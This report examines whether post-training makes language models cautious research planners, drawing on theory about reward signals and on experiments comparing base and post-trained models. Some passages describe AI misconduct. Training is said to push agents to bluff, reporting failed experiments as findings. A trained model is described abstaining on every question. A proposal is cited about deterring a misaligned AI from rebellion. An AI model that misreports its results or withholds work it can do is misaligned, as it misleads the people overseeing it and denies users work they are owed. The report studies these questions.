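# Does post-training make language models conservative, risk-averse research planners?

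## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Developers also run these models as agents that plan a task, write and run code, read the results and decide on the next step, often for days and with little human help. Some of these agents do research. Some researchers suspect that post-training, the later stages of training that make a model helpful, careful and good at tasks with checkable answers, also makes it risk-averse in choosing problems, so that it prefers a small, nearly certain result to a large, uncertain one. Others attribute this risk aversion to the agents' instructions and procedures, and expect it to go away when those change.

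### How developers train a language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (word fragment) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It typically starts with instruction tuning, according to *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how post-training changes the values models express. In this stage, developers train the base model on requests paired with good answers until it answers requests itself. Preference training normally follows. Human or AI raters compare answers, and developers train the model towards the answers the raters prefer, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The best-known form of preference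 training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A newer stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) defines it by its use of rewards based on properties of the output that a machine can verify. For example, a program runs tests on the model's code or compares its answer to a sum with the known answer, and the model earns reward only for output that passes.

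*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for one family of models, and the team released the model from every stage. Building the larger base model took about 47 days of computing, and post-training it took about nine. One version, Olmo 3 Think, went through instruction tuning, then preference training, then RLVR. Another, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RLVR, so outsiders can study that stage by itself. The line between base and post-trained is still blurry, because late in base training the team deliberately mixed in instruction data and "thinking traces" (reasoning written out step by step). Base training therefore already covered some of what instruction tuning teaches, and a comparison that starts from the base model could understate the effect of such data.

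Other developers mix the stages more freely. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes recent systems that combine instruction examples, preference training, reinforcement learning and material from stronger "teacher" models. Because "post-training" covers several methods, a finding about post-training as a whole doesn't show which method caused the effect.

### Why the choice of problem matters

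A model's own leanings about research problems matter mainly when the model, rather than a person, picks the problem. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and several thousand dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors rejected what they produced. According to the team, agents can hill-climb when a program can score the result, by making a small change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. But they "can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses", nor can they use this method to decide what evidence would settle a question or to see that an approach has failed.

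Two members of that team explained the consequence in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. If agents speed up only the checkable part of research, the slowest remaining part limits overall progress. Suppose checkable work takes half of a project's time. Doing that work 100 times faster would make the whole project slightly less than twice as fast. The two are open about their prior view that runaway AI progress is unlikely, but the arithmetic does not depend on it. A planner that avoided hard and valuable problems would be one such bottleneck, and it would be difficult to notice because each project it finished would look like a success.

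### The claim and the rival view

The worry predates the agents. In his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that AI developers are "building very obedient students, not revolutionaries". He argued partly from his own experience. He had excelled at exams and then found himself a mediocre researcher, because he could predict what a teacher would ask but struggled to question what he had learned. He thought the tests developers use to measure their models reward the same exam skill, since even the hardest consist of questions with closed answers. In his view, obedience is a good trait in an assistant but a bad one in someone who has to ask whether the textbooks are wrong.

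Wolf criticised the general direction of AI development. The narrower claim is that post-training is to blame. On this account, instruction tuning teaches the model to do what the request says. Preference training teaches it to give answers that raters like immediately, and raters cannot see a benefit that lies years away. RLVR rewards passing the check and gives no reward for a near miss on a problem worth solving. Over a very large number of trials, the model learns that what counts is results that someone can recognise as good at once, and it applies this lesson when it is free to choose a research problem. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, lists a version of this among the known hazards of reinforcement learning, in which the model concentrates on rewards that are easy to get and produces less novel work. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model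 for philosophy and conceptual research* makes the practical suggestion that a checkpoint saved partway through training may be better at open-ended thinking than the finished model.

The strongest version of the claim makes three testable predictions. A post-trained model should choose safer problems than the base model it came from. It should keep choosing them even when asked for ambitious ones. And it should show this preference in research planning even if it was never trained to pick research problems.

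Most people who voice this suspicion have not tested it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that reinforcement learning may make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". He called this the more whimsical of his two explanations for why a model swaps one software bug for another and back again.

On the rival view, an agent does what its workflow rewards, where the workflow includes its instructions, tools, budget and acceptance rules. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, argue for this view from a single agent that ran about a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition model. After each experiment, the agent compared the new design with the best so far, kept it as the new starting point if it was better, and otherwise discarded it. This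 rule is greedy hill-climbing, so the agent could not keep several designs alive, go back to an earlier fork, or combine two ideas that fail separately but might work together. A human postdoc following the same procedure, or a base model that could somehow follow it, would produce an equally incremental record. On this view, the problem is also easy to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents produced more novel ideas once a filter rejected unsurprising proposals, although the objective they were optimising stayed the same.

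Safdar and Saadeldin support the rival view only in part. After a bold idea failed, their agent retreated to small steps even when the rules allowed another bold attempt, and they attribute this remaining caution to the model itself. They concede that they ran no controlled comparison of workflows and had no human work on the same problem. Even if the model is the source, the habit could just as well come from pretraining as from post-training.

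Both views could be partly right, because post-training might give a model a cautious default that a single sentence in the prompt can undo. They disagree about whether the model shifts fully to long shots when the instructions ask for them and the acceptance rule rewards them, and whether it keeps choosing them over a project of several weeks.

### Four meanings of "conservative"

Part of the trouble in reading the evidence is that people use one adjective for at least four things.

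A model may have narrow output, meaning that its answers hardly differ when it is asked the same question a hundred times. The usual term for how much the answers differ is output diversity. It describes the whole set of answers and doesn't measure how daring any of them is, so a model with narrow output could still propose the same wild project every time.

A risk-averse chooser will give up a gamble for a sure sum smaller than the gamble's expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. In an example from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, a risk-averse chooser takes a sure $40 over a half-chance of $100, which has an expected value of $50. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value, and a risk-seeking one will take a gamble with a lower expected value than the sure alternative. Economists measure these attitudes by the certainty equivalent, the sure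 sum that the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. Forethought recommends training risk aversion into AI systems, arguing that a misaligned but risk-averse system would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on a rebellion. The proposal concerns resources that the system itself would hold, and it doesn't require the system to prefer dull research problems.

A model shows a preference for easy goals when it sets its own task or picks one from a list and chooses what it will probably manage. The goals may have no stated payoffs, so the model need not be weighing risk. The claim is about the research form of this preference, conservative planning, which means choosing problems or next steps with a high chance of a small result over those with a low chance of a large one. Tests of what a model chooses to work on come closest to measuring it.

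Last, a model may hedge its wording, qualifying its statements or declining to commit itself. Hedging concerns how someone reports a result and is weak evidence of which problem they chose. One of the human reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues complained that a paper was "dense and heavily hedged", and the agent that wrote it had also dropped its most ambitious target within the first ten hours. A reader could call both "conservative", but hedged prose is compatible with a very daring choice of subject, while dropping the target would matter for the claim even if the prose had been bold.

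### One choice with three possible causes

Even when an agent clearly plans conservatively, the cause can't be identified from that behavior alone. Suppose a hypothetical agent can work on one of three projects. Project A is almost certain to succeed but is worth little, project C is unlikely to succeed but has a large payoff, and project B is in between on both.

| Project | Chance of success | Worth if it succeeds | Expected value | Reward for success only | Square-root valuation | Pessimistic odds |
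|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.40 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.05 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

By expected value C comes first and A last. Three quite different agents would nevertheless pick A.

An agent that has learned to care only about whether it succeeds ignores the "worth" column and ranks the projects by their chances, 0.95 against 0.40 and 0.05. For an agent with a square-root valuation, each extra unit of payoff counts for less than the one before, so it values 4 at 2 and 40 at about 6.3. Multiplied by the chances, this gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.32. Such an agent is risk-averse in the strict sense. Its certainty equivalent for C is only 0.1, meaning it would accept a guaranteed 0.1 units in place of a project worth 2.0 on average. The pessimist takes the payoffs at face value but underestimates the chances of B and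 C, putting them at 0.20 and 0.02, so both come out at 0.80, just below A.

All three agents choose A, so an experimenter can distinguish them only by changing the conditions. If the experimenter tells them the true odds, the pessimist switches to C while the other two stay with A. If the experimenter raises the payoff of C from 40 to 4,000, the square-root agent switches as well (0.05 times about 63 is more than 3), while the agent that cares only about success stays with A.

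The example also shows why caution that is reasonable for one researcher can be a bad policy for a company that runs many copies of an agent. A hundred A projects yield at most 100, while a hundred independent C projects yield 200 on average and have about an 88% chance of at least three successes, worth 120 or more. This calculation assumes the projects are independent, but copies of a model with narrow output might all choose the same long shot.

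### The test for attribution

If a study found that scientists choose B and C more often than an agent does, that would not be direct evidence about post-training. The base model may already have favoured A because it learned from a literature full of modest results, or the workflow may have rewarded choosing A. The agent may also lack skill, which can make the cautious choice correct. If its real chances of success are 0.20 at B and 0.01 at C, those projects have expected values of 0.80 and 0.40 for it, and A is the best of the three.

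A direct test compares the same model before and after post-training, on the same choices and within the same workflow. Both versions share the same pretraining, so it can't explain a difference between them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) applies a version of this test to cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement also studied in people. The researchers trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times each on the same instruction data with different random seeds, to see how much the biases vary by chance. Then they swapped the instruction data between the models. Biases caused by the data should move with the data, but across 32 biases the patterns mostly stayed with the model, as expected if pretraining caused them.

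One bias in that study, the certainty effect, is close to the subject of this report. It is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, which Itzhak and colleagues scored from −1 to 1. After the models' original instruction tuning, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 and fell from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo. A before-and-after comparison in one model family can therefore give the opposite result from the same comparison in another. The study covers only instruction tuning, which is not the stage most proponents of the claim have in mind, so it is more useful as an example of how to test the claim than for settling it.

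The test is hard to run on research planning. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so experimenters have to show it worked examples, and they should show the post-trained model the same ones. Post-training also makes models more skilled, which changes their true chances of success. Unless experimenters state or measure those chances, a shift towards harder problems could simply reflect an accurate estimate of improved ability. Many developers also do not release their base models. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, has no released base version.

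Experiments that change only the prompt or the workflow can show how far a finished model's behaviour will move, which matters to anyone who wants to use it for research. They can't show whether post-training made the model cautious. An agent's caution could come from post-training even if a prompt can remove it, or from the base model even if no prompt can.

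## What the training signals reward, in theory

If post-training makes models cautious, something in its rewards must favour caution. People who think it does suspect the comparisons behind preference training, the way raters and tests treat expressions of doubt, and the pass-or-fail rewards of RLVR. Simple arithmetic shows what a model would learn from each if training worked perfectly, and these predictions differ enough for experiments to tell them apart.

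### Preference training

Developers cannot ask a person to judge every answer that a model gives during training, so they train a second model, the reward model, on pairs of answers that people have compared, and use it to score new answers. The standard method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters choose one answer over the other. With no gap, raters would split evenly, and with a gap of 1, about 73% would choose the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that score well.

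Taken literally, this goal produces a model that gives one answer for ever. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the highest average score comes from giving the single best-scoring answer every time, since any other answer pulls the average down. This would be so even if the scores matched human preferences perfectly. To avoid that outcome, developers subtract from the score the penalty for moving far from the starting model. Its name, the KL penalty, comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Under this penalty the best policy has a simple form:

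new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With the penalty β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of the first answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, and leaves the weight of the second unchanged. The trained model then gives the first answer 88% of the time. With β at 0.25, it does so 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model, depending on the β that the developer picks.

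The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the starting model had given the better answer only 10% of the time, the same training (β at 0.5) would raise that to 45%, and the trained model would still give the worse answer more often. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe this as a bias that the trained model inherits from the starting model through the penalty. A model that rarely proposed bold projects before preference training could therefore still rarely propose them afterwards, even if raters liked them, and the cause would then lie in an earlier stage of training.

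Xiao and colleagues point out that without the penalty, a model trained on raters who split 51% to 49% gives the majority's answer every time. They call this preference collapse. They also tried a different penalty, which rewards the model for spreading its answers, on two small open models. By their measure of distance, the models ended up 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than under standard RLHF.

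The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, and actual training may not get there. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit KL penalty made little difference compared with stopping training early. The formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

Preference training concentrates a model on whatever scores highest, whether bold or safe. If raters preferred wild ideas, it would produce a model that proposes the same wild idea again and again. It produces caution only if the scores favour safe ideas, and the use of pairwise comparisons is one reason they might.

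Suppose a hundred raters mark two research ideas out of ten. All of them give the safe idea a 6. The bold idea gets a 10 from 45 raters and a 3 from the other 55, so its average is slightly higher, at 6.15. But if the same raters choose which idea they prefer, the safe one wins by 55 to 45. A reward model that learns only from such choices will score the safe idea higher, because a comparison records which idea a rater preferred but not by how much. Trained on these scores with no penalty, a model would always propose the safe idea. With β at 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, it would propose the safe idea about 60% of the time.

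Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this. When raters differ in ways the reward model has no information about, the standard method ranks each option by its average win rate against the others, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. Very high and very low opinions then carry less weight than they would in an average of the raters' opinions.

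They also simulated a case in which raters disagree about some options. Each option is a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are safe, meaning each is worth its own number to every rater. Options from 0.8 upwards are worth double their number to half the raters and nothing to the rest. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than any safe option, but it wins only 50% of comparisons across all the options, the same as a safe option worth 0.4. The scores that preference learning produced closely followed the win rates rather than the averages.

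The same work shows that if raters disagree about every option to the same degree and in the same pattern, the problem goes away, because the ranking by win rate normally matches the ranking by average. The argument therefore assumes that bold ideas divide raters more than safe ones do, which seems likely for research proposals. Disagreement in general is common. Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

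The best objection is that comparisons penalise ideas with minority appeal, which is different from penalising risk. An idea that 55 raters mark 7 and 45 raters mark 1 averages only 4.3, yet it beats a safe idea rated 6 in most comparisons. An idea that usually turns out slightly better than the safe one but occasionally ends in disaster could therefore do well. Comparisons do penalise long shots, though, and the debate about research is about that kind of risk.

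The raters also rarely judged research plans. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined public data sets made up of comparisons of summaries, web-assisted answers and chatbot replies. Training on these would make a model a conservative planner only if its tendency toward broadly acceptable replies carried over to its choice of research problem. That might happen, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

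Developers could also add caution on purpose. To stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into harmful replies, Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate the whole spread of opinion about an answer, then scored each answer near the bottom of its spread. One version favoured the harmful reply on 13% of jailbreak prompts, against 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy at judging ordinary helpfulness was 66%, against 68%. Under this kind of scoring, the bold idea in the example would count as a 3 and lose to the safe idea even if ninety raters out of a hundred gave it a 10. This is sensible for requests about weapons but would be a poor way to choose research.

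### How raters and tests treat doubt

Hedged writing is weak evidence that a model plans timidly, and training incentives mostly push models towards confident answers rather than expressions of doubt.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of guessing correctly expects 0.1 points from a guess and nothing from a blank. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so "I don't know" is never the best response under this scoring. Of ten widely used benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give partial credit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy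 incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

Human raters' preferences also discourage hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model on answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") scored 4.03 on average, statements with a marker of certainty scored 0.82, and statements with a hedge scored −1.86. In the data behind that reward model, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They did not favour emphatic certainty either, so they seem to dislike doubt in particular. Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families. The base models used more hedges than markers of certainty, and the RLHF models did the reverse.

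Those models are old, but newer ones share the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated bluntly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the hedge to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. The bias was fairly shallow. Fein and colleagues found a single direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and removing it greatly reduced the effect without retraining.

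RLVR seems to have a similar effect. According to *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), models refuse unanswerable questions less often after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and mixing unanswerable maths problems into the training reduces this drop in refusals. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1.

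All this suggests that training would teach an agent to bluff, for example by writing up a failed experiment as a finding or reporting that a hopeless project is going well. Bluffing would not in itself lead the agent to avoid hard problems. If declining a problem and failing at it both earn nothing, the agent loses nothing by trying. If its confident claims also reflect what it expects to happen, it will overrate long shots, the opposite of what the pessimist does in the three-project example.

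Pretraining also contributes to bluffing. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. The paper also notes that RLHF has reduced some kinds of error, such as repeating conspiracy theories.

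The strongest objection to the bluffing prediction is that it depends on the scoring rule, which developers can change. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. If a similar rule deducted nine points for each failed research project, a rational agent would attempt only projects that are at least 90% likely to work.

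*KARL* (2026) describes an extreme effect of penalizing wrong answers. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on factual questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right 30% of the time early in training averages −0.4 points per answer, so abstaining scores better. In the experiments, the model gradually came to abstain on every question and never recovered. The training method learns from differences in score between attempts at the same question, and when every attempt is an abstention, they all score 0.

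This mechanism comes closest to the conservative planner that people worry about, since the model stopped trying before it had learned what it could do. But the effect came from deducting points for failure, which ordinary right-or-wrong scoring does not do, and it can be adjusted. *KARL* proposes a different reward to avoid the collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Whether a model guesses or abstains therefore depends on training details that most companies do not publish.

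### Pass-or-fail rewards

Most proponents of the claim have the RLVR stage in mind. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if a program accepts the output and 0 if it does not, so a project with probability p of passing earns p on average, regardless of its worth. This is why an agent that cares only about success picks project A in the three-project example. A failed attempt earns 0 whether it taught the researchers a great deal or nothing.

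The KL formula shows how this could shape a model's choice of method. Suppose an agent can attack a problem by a routine method that passes 60% of the time or an unfamiliar one that passes 20% of the time, and the starting model uses them equally often. If the agent can't improve either chance, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.2. The trained model then uses the routine method 69% of the time with β at 0.5, and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. This would be true even if the unfamiliar method led to far more useful solutions, because the reward only measures whether a solution passes.

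Even so, a pass-or-fail reward does not make an agent risk-averse in the economist's sense. Suppose an agent has one experiment left and needs to improve a score by 5 points to pass. A small adjustment will certainly add 1 point. A radical redesign has a 10% chance of adding 6 points and otherwise adds nothing, for an average gain of 0.6. The agent should choose the redesign, because the small adjustment is sure to fail. An agent that has learned from many such situations will take poor gambles when it is behind and play safe when it is ahead, so the behavior an observer sees will depend on where the pass mark is. A demanding pass mark rewards ambition, unless it is so high that every attempt fails.

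A more basic objection to blaming RLVR for the choice of problem is that the model never makes that choice in training. A developer gives it a maths question or a broken program to solve. Methods like the one used in *KARL* also compare attempts at the same problem with each other, so they reinforce the better attempts at each problem but never reinforce picking an easy problem over a hard one. An easy problem that the model always solves teaches it nothing, because all the attempts earn the same reward.

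If RLVR causes conservative planning, the caution has to spread from the smaller decisions a model makes inside a task. An agent fixing a program, for example, decides which explanation of the bug to test first and whether to patch a function or rewrite it. When an attempt passes, training reinforces all the decisions that led to it, so if patching passes more often than rewriting, the agent will learn to patch. A research project is also a series of decisions about what to do next, so the agent might apply the same habit there, and then to the choice of the project itself. If so, caution should be stronger in the choice of next steps than in the choice of topic, and it should grow with the amount of RLVR.

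Post-training could also make a model a cautious research planner by giving it a cautious character. On one simple theory, a base model can imitate many kinds of people, and post-training selects one of them, a careful and obliging assistant. That sort of person might also propose modest projects, so the model could become cautious in its research plans without being rewarded for it. However, instruction tuning alone could have the same result, and heavy reinforcement learning might reward behaviour that resembles no human character.

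Another argument is that RLVR would leave research taste, the ability to judge which long and uncertain projects are worth starting, undeveloped, because training improves only the abilities that a model uses in the attempts that earn reward. A child learns something about which questions are worth asking when she thinks up her own science project, carries it out and sees how it goes, but following somebody else's design teaches her only how to carry it out. A base model doesn't choose the text it learns from, and RLVR lets a model decide how to solve a problem but not which problem to solve, so the model would become highly skilled without learning what to work on. The proposed remedy is to let models choose more of what they learn from, and to begin early because, on this view, later training cannot easily change what pretraining has fixed.

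This argument from analogy has a gap. Its proponents accept that a model learns from maths and code to recognise which of its partial attempts look promising, so they need to explain why none of that judgement would help it choose a problem. The argument also doesn't imply that post-training makes models risk-averse. A model with untrained taste would probably fall back on the kinds of project most common in its pretraining text, so its plans would look conservative, but its base model's plans would too.

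*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* argues that RLVR may harm open-ended work. It favors an earlier checkpoint because a heavily trained model may have fewer distinct ideas, lose the habit of admitting uncertainty, and write in a compressed style that hides its mistakes. The essay also argues that training the model against an AI judge of philosophical quality would not help, because the model would converge on the judge's existing views.

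The essay also gives reasons to doubt its own proposal. RLVR seems to be where models learn to hold a long argument together and check its steps, which conceptual research also requires. The training may make unusual ideas rarer without removing them, in which case asking for many answers could recover them. An early checkpoint free of RLVR's influence may not exist, because developers often train models on written reasoning from earlier models that had already gone through RLVR. The essay's author knew of no test that compared checkpoints on this kind of work. The proposal is a hypothesis that a company could test fairly cheaply if it has kept its checkpoints. One possible outcome is that an earlier checkpoint proposes ideas and the finished model criticizes them.

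### Predictions

The table shows what to expect if a model learned each signal fully and applied it outside its training tasks.

| Training signal | Output diversity | Gambles with stated odds | Choice of goals | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference ratings | Falls, especially under a weak KL penalty | The option most raters would pick, however large the possible gain | Ideas with broad appeal over ideas that a minority loves | Direct, with few hedges |
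| Right-or-wrong scoring of answers | No clear prediction | Accepts any gamble that costs nothing to lose | Attempts hard goals as readily as it guesses at hard questions | Bluffing, unless mistakes cost points |
| RLVR on assigned tasks | Falls towards methods that usually pass | The best chance of success, whatever the payoff; long shots only when nothing else can pass | Easy goals, if habits from inside tasks carry over | Confident final answers |

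## Experiments on variety before and after post-training

Preference training and RLVR should both make a model's answers more alike. This is the easiest of the predictions above to test, because it requires only a base model, its post-trained version and a way of counting how many different answers each gives to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which reported that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

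### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests models on tasks that directly penalise predictability. It compares the base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with four post-trained versions, using the sizes with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta post-trained one of the four. The other three come from Tulu 3, an open recipe that runs from instruction tuning through preference training to reinforcement learning.

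The simplest task was to name a random whole number from 0 to 10. West and Potts collected 1,500 answers from each model. The post-trained models strongly preferred 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The base model also answered 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training may have exaggerated a preference from pretraining.

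When asked for ten such numbers in a row, the post-trained models failed in a different way. Each most often gave a list with no repeats, as people tend to do when they fake randomness. A fair draw of ten numbers from eleven contains about three repeats on average, and has none only about once in 650 tries. The base model's lists most often had three repeats, as expected.

In the games, the opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities for its next move. In rock paper scissors it played whatever would beat the model's most likely move, and in hide and seek it searched the model's most likely hiding place. Only an unpredictable player can compete with such an opponent. The table gives the 70-billion-parameter models' scores, calculated as the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

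| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3, instruction tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3, preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-training | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Instruction tuning alone lowered the model's score only a little at rock paper scissors but by 45 points at hide and seek. Preference training lowered both scores a good deal more. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of Tulu 3, changed either score by less than 4 points, so most of the drop came before the stage that proponents of the claim usually blame.

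For the last task, West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter models write four-line poems about everyday subjects such as coffee and sleep. On each of four subjects, people compared five poems from the base model with five from each of two post-trained models. Separate groups judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Judges chose a base-model poem as the most original on all four subjects, the most pleasant on none and their favorite on one. One of the base model's coffee poems was about what caffeine does to receptors in the brain, while the post-trained models wrote about rich aromas and the morning.

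The contests were small, with 60 comparisons each, but they suggest how preference training could work against unusual ideas. The judges' preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The judges could recognise an original poem but usually preferred something else. A developer who trained on such preferences would train originality out, or at least have no reason to keep it. However, the contest format helped the base model, because only the best poem counted and the median preference rank of its poems was 10.5 out of 15.

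### How large the loss is

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B with its post-trained version by taking ten answers from each model to each of a set of open-ended requests and grouping the answers that meant the same thing. The base model's answers fell into 8.13 groups on average and the post-trained model's into 2.58, so the base model was 3.15 times as diverse. For instance, when asked for a summer destination in the United States, the post-trained model tends to name the same place every time.

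A reward model gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28 and the post-trained model's answers an average of 7.62. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so the ratio of 5.95 between these averages is hard to interpret. A reward model may also give a good answer a low score because it is unusual. Even so, the gap is too wide for a bias against unusual answers to explain alone, and many of the base model's extra answers must have been bad.

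*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar gap for a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Liu had the base and post-trained versions answer 200 questions ten times each. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and two answers counted as the same if they shared enough pairs of letters. The base model averaged 9.26 distinct answers per question and the post-trained model 3.58. The post-trained model gave the same answer all ten times on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

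This gap depends heavily on how long the answers are. The main comparison seems to have cut answers off at 40 tokens. When Liu varied the limit on 50 of the questions, the post-trained model gave 3.02 distinct answers at 40 tokens, 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Part of that rise comes from the measure, because longer texts overlap less in their letter pairs even when they mean the same. Counting by meaning instead makes the post-trained model look less varied. Over all 790 questions, it gave a single answer on 40% by letter pairs and on 79% by meaning, because it often reworded one answer ten times.

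Other model families lost much less. Counted by letter pairs, the post-trained Llama-3.2-3B gave 7.27 distinct answers and Mistral-7B gave 7.87. Liu also ran the 8-billion Tulu 3, a smaller version of the model that did so badly at hide and seek. It gave 9.31 distinct answers against 9.46 for its base model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model can therefore be nearly as varied as its base on factual questions and still do very badly when it needs to be unpredictable. Post-training usually reduces variety, but a figure like "three times less diverse" applies only to one model, one task and one way of counting.

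### Where in training the loss arises

Liu measured the variety of answers at each training stage of Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B. The base model gave an average of 9.28 distinct answers out of ten, the instruction-tuned version 8.63 and the version with preference training 8.01. Liu concludes that preference training drives the collapse in variety, because the share of questions that got only one distinct answer rose from 1.5% to 4% at that stage. But that is a rise from three questions to eight, and the number of distinct answers fell about as much during instruction tuning as during preference training.

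Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the same question on a larger scale in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, comparing three training routes from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The Think route began with instruction tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two stronger teacher models. The Instruct route began with a similar number of examples without reasoning traces, drawn from a wider range of sources. Both routes then had preference training and RLVR. The RL-Zero route went straight from the base model to RLVR.

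Karouzos and colleagues ran 13 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and questions on which people hold different values. They took 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage of post-training, averaged over the tasks.

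| Route | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think route's loss of variety happened during instruction tuning. Preference training reduced variety much more on the Instruct route, because there was still variety left to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since two related teachers write alike and a model trained to copy them will too. The comparison is complicated by the fact that Instruct's instruction tuning began from the already collapsed Think model. The 62% is therefore a partial recovery, and some of it could come from the retraining itself rather than the broader data. The two routes also ended with nearly the same variety, so the broader data delayed the loss but did not prevent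 it.

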